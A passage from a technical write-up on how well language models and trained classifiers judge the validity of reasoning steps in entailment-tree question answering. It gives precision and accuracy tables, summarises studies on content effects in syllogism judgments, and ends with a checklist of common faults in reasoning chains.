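$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Judge | Precision, science | Recall, science | F0.5, science | F0.5, HotpotQA |
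|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer 11B | 45 | 68 | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 40 | 72 | 44 | 48 |
| GPT-4, RDTE rules and examples | 55 | 90 | 59 | 53 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's ratings | 68 | 57 | 66 | 56 |

More than half of the science steps that Entailer's model accepted were bad by this standard. Entailer scored 38 on HotpotQA, only about 6 points higher than a judge that accepts every step would score if 27% of steps were good.

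The comparison is a little unfair to Entailer. Its entailment score is not supposed to depend on whether the premises are true, while a science step with a false premise fails under RDTE. But HotpotQA steps were not rated for truth, and Entailer did worse on them, perhaps partly because it was not trained on such questions.

Precision matters more than recall in this kind of search. If the judge rejects a good step, the program may find another among its samples, but if the judge accepts a bad one, the program can waste calls proving the premises of a worthless argument and then choose an answer because of it.

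Suppose a model writes 100 candidate steps, 27 of them good. At the precision and recall in the table, Entailer's model would accept about 18 good steps and 22 bad ones. The trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, would accept about 15 good ones and 7 bad ones. The difference grows with depth. If a program built a two-step chain by picking at random from the accepted steps, both steps would be good 20% of the time with Entailer's model and 46% of the time with RoBERTa.

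The same study used its better judges in TreeWise, a program that searches WorldTree or Wikipedia for support. GPT-4 was too slow and expensive to judge every candidate, so RoBERTa and ChatGPT learned from its ratings of about 24,000 steps in each subject area. The older version of TreeWise used a prompted ChatGPT and NELLIE's RoBERTa judge.

| | Accuracy, older judges | Accuracy, new judges | Tree quality, older judges | Tree quality, new judges |
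|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank questions, WorldTree facts | 72.8% | 79.2% | 71.6 | 75.2 |
| EntailmentBank questions, Wikipedia | 69.0% | 73.2% | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 46.1% | 51.3% | 62.9 | 66.6 |

In the first row, changing only the judges led to about 22 more correct answers on the 340 questions. By comparison, sampling more steps and growing deeper trees had hardly changed Entailer's accuracy.

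The gain in tree quality is weaker evidence. GPT-4 scored every step under the RDTE rules, and each tree received the score of its worst step. Since the new judges were trained on GPT-4's ratings under the same rules, some of the improvement may just be closer agreement with GPT-4.

A better judge also seems to matter more when the program has many candidates to choose from. A simpler system that built five trees one step at a time gained 2.7 points from the better judge on the first set of questions, and one that wrote each of its five trees in one go gained nothing.

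Weir and colleagues checked NELLIE's trees by hand. Of 50 trees for correct answers, they found 39 perfectly acceptable, and most of the other 11 were incomplete at one step. In trees for wrong answers, they found that a word can change its meaning between steps, a fault that checking each sentence separately would not reveal. In one tree, the conclusion that cutting wood with a saw requires light rests on the premise that "saw requires light", which the program supported with the fact that seeing requires light.

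### Judging truth and validity separately

A judge of reasoning steps can score well by noticing false statements instead of bad reasoning. *BARDA* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) presents a dataset of 3,000 steps and 9,000 statements for measuring the two abilities separately. Each statement is labeled true or false, and each step is labeled by whether its conclusion would reasonably follow if its premises were true. Factual accuracy is the score on the statement labels, and reasoning accuracy is the score on the step labels.

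The dataset mixes true and false statements with valid and invalid steps. GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, had a factual accuracy of 87.1% and a reasoning accuracy of 79.2%, but the second figure hides large differences:

| Statements | Step | Example | GPT-4 right about the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Valid | Armor is metal, metal conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity | 92.1% |
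| All true | Invalid | Armor is metal, metal conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity | 42.1% |
| At least one false | Valid | Armor is wood, wood conducts electricity, so armor conducts electricity | 75.2% |
| At least one false | Invalid | Armor is wood, wood conducts heat, so armor conducts electricity | 90.0% |

GPT-4 accepted 58% of the invalid steps whose premises and conclusion were true. Filtering out false premises can't remove these steps, because they have none. They are bad explanations of right answers, so measuring accuracy doesn't reveal them either. If a filter left only steps made of true statements, with valid and invalid steps in the same proportions as in BaRDa, about 22% of the steps GPT-4 accepted would be invalid.

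A judge's score also depends heavily on the labeled steps used to test it. With the same simple prompt, GPT-4 had an F0.5 of 83 on BaRDa and 44 on RDTE's science steps. About 60% of BaRDa's steps are valid, which makes high precision easier to reach, and Clark and colleagues chose the crowdsourced steps on which workers agreed most. To learn how a judge will do in a search, an evaluator needs to test it on steps from that search, including the doubtful ones.

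### Judges since 2025

The GPT-4 figures date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models judge steps better, but tests from 2025 and 2026 still show some of the same weaknesses.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. They measured the content effect, which is 0 if the truth of the conclusion has no influence on the models' judgments of validity and 1 if it completely determines them.

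| | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

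The bias also appears in the models' activations. The direction that separates "valid" from "invalid" is similar to the one that separates "true" from "false", and adding the true/false direction to the activations can change whether a model judges an argument valid. Entailer's one-word step score is like the immediate answers, which models give without reasoning first, so a builder using a current model should probably let it reason before it scores a step.

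Another remedy is to hide the subject matter. The 2026 SemEval competition on syllogisms, described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), penalised systems for content effects. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing each argument to its abstract structure made these effects much smaller. For chains, the judge would assess each step in a form such as "X is made of Y, and Y conducts Z, so X conducts Z". If the judge rejects a step in this form, the cause may be a missing premise rather than a bad argument.

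A judge's ratings also depend on what it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, judged explanations of why a system had denied a request. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. When asked whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request allowed, GPT-6 Luna had an AUROC of 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67. An explanation can give a true reason and still omit another that would block the request, much as a chain's premises can all be true but not enough to establish its conclusion. Asking the judge "Could the conclusion be false if these premises were true?" will therefore probably work better than asking "Is this reasoning correct?"

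Judges can also miss a lost qualification. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on texts with small edits. They detected edits that made a claim cover more cases, but largely missed edits that made a claim more definite. The belt buckle chain has this second fault, since it goes from "sometimes" to "will".

For arguments that translate into formal logic, a solver is still more reliable than a model's verdict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, compared several judges with human experts on proofs from supplied premises:

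| Judge | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translating, solver checking | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The same DeepSeek model therefore did far better at translating than at judging. But Wu and colleagues generated their problems from logical formulas, so the problems are easy to translate back. To translate everyday steps, the model would first have to supply the unstated premises.

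Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily make the verdict more trustworthy. In a small study of human rights cases, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other much more than three human annotators did, but their shared verdicts did not match the humans' well. The quality of the reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether the predicted ruling was right. An evaluator should therefore score chains and answers separately, and check the verdicts of any panel of model judges against human labels.

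Some evidence suggests that models now write more complete steps. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), models split the claim that an AI agent had completed its task into smaller claims, much as Entailer splits a hypothesis. Three models then judged whether the smaller claims were sufficient for the larger one. On two of the three benchmarks, the judges found GPT-5.6 Sol's claims sufficient in 85% to 99% of checks and Qwen-3.8 27B's in 67% to 82%, depending on the benchmark and the judge. These figures aren't comparable with RDTE's 27%, because the task is different, the steps don't include arguments for wrong answers, and no people checked them.

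The models did worse when King and colleagues had them reword general claims to fit a specific task without changing their meaning. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judges found that the two versions entailed each other in only 37% to 75% of cases. A premise that looks like a paraphrase may therefore make a different claim.

Entailer's chains are easier to check than free-form reasoning. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most of the wrong steps in reasoning models' long traces played no part in the final answer, so finding an error there is little help in judging whether the answer is right. Errors are more worth finding in an Entailer chain because every premise affects the chain's score.

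### An inspection list

Someone inspecting a system should read chains of several depths, for both right and wrong answers. If 70% of the chains in a random sample of 100 are good, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. It is best to judge each step before looking up the answer, because people tend to accept a bad argument for a conclusion they believe. A few of the steps the program rejected are worth reading too, since they show whether the filter is too strict.

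| Fault | How it shows in the chain | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The step is convincing, but a reference source contradicts a premise | Correct the premise in the context and run the search again. If the premise cites a document, check it against the document |
| Faulty question | A second option has an equally good chain, or a key word has two readings | Leave the question out of the accuracy figures, or ask the user which reading is meant |
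| Near-tautology | One premise could replace the conclusion without changing what a reader learns | Score the entailment in both directions, and sample again if both pass |
| Invalid step | The same argument works for a wrong option, as with plants, food and chickens | Put each wrong option into the argument, and have the judge reason before scoring |
| Reversed inference | The premises give one way to do something, and the conclusion says it is required | Ask whether there is another way, such as heating food without a fire |
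| Ignored exception | A premise says what is "often" or "generally" so, and the conclusion applies it to one case | Ask about that case directly: "Are a strawberry's seeds on the inside?" |
| Lost qualification | "Sometimes" or "can" in a premise becomes "is" or "will" in the conclusion | Restore the qualification, or require a premise about this particular object |
| Missing link | Part of the conclusion has no counterpart in the premises | Split the conclusion into smaller claims and require support for each, as *CLATTER* (2025) does when checking text against a source |
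| Changed meaning | A word has one sense in a premise and another in the step below it, as with "saw" | Replace the word with its definition throughout the chain |
| Useless premise | The step is just as convincing without it | Delete the premise, score the step again, and look for faults it was hiding |
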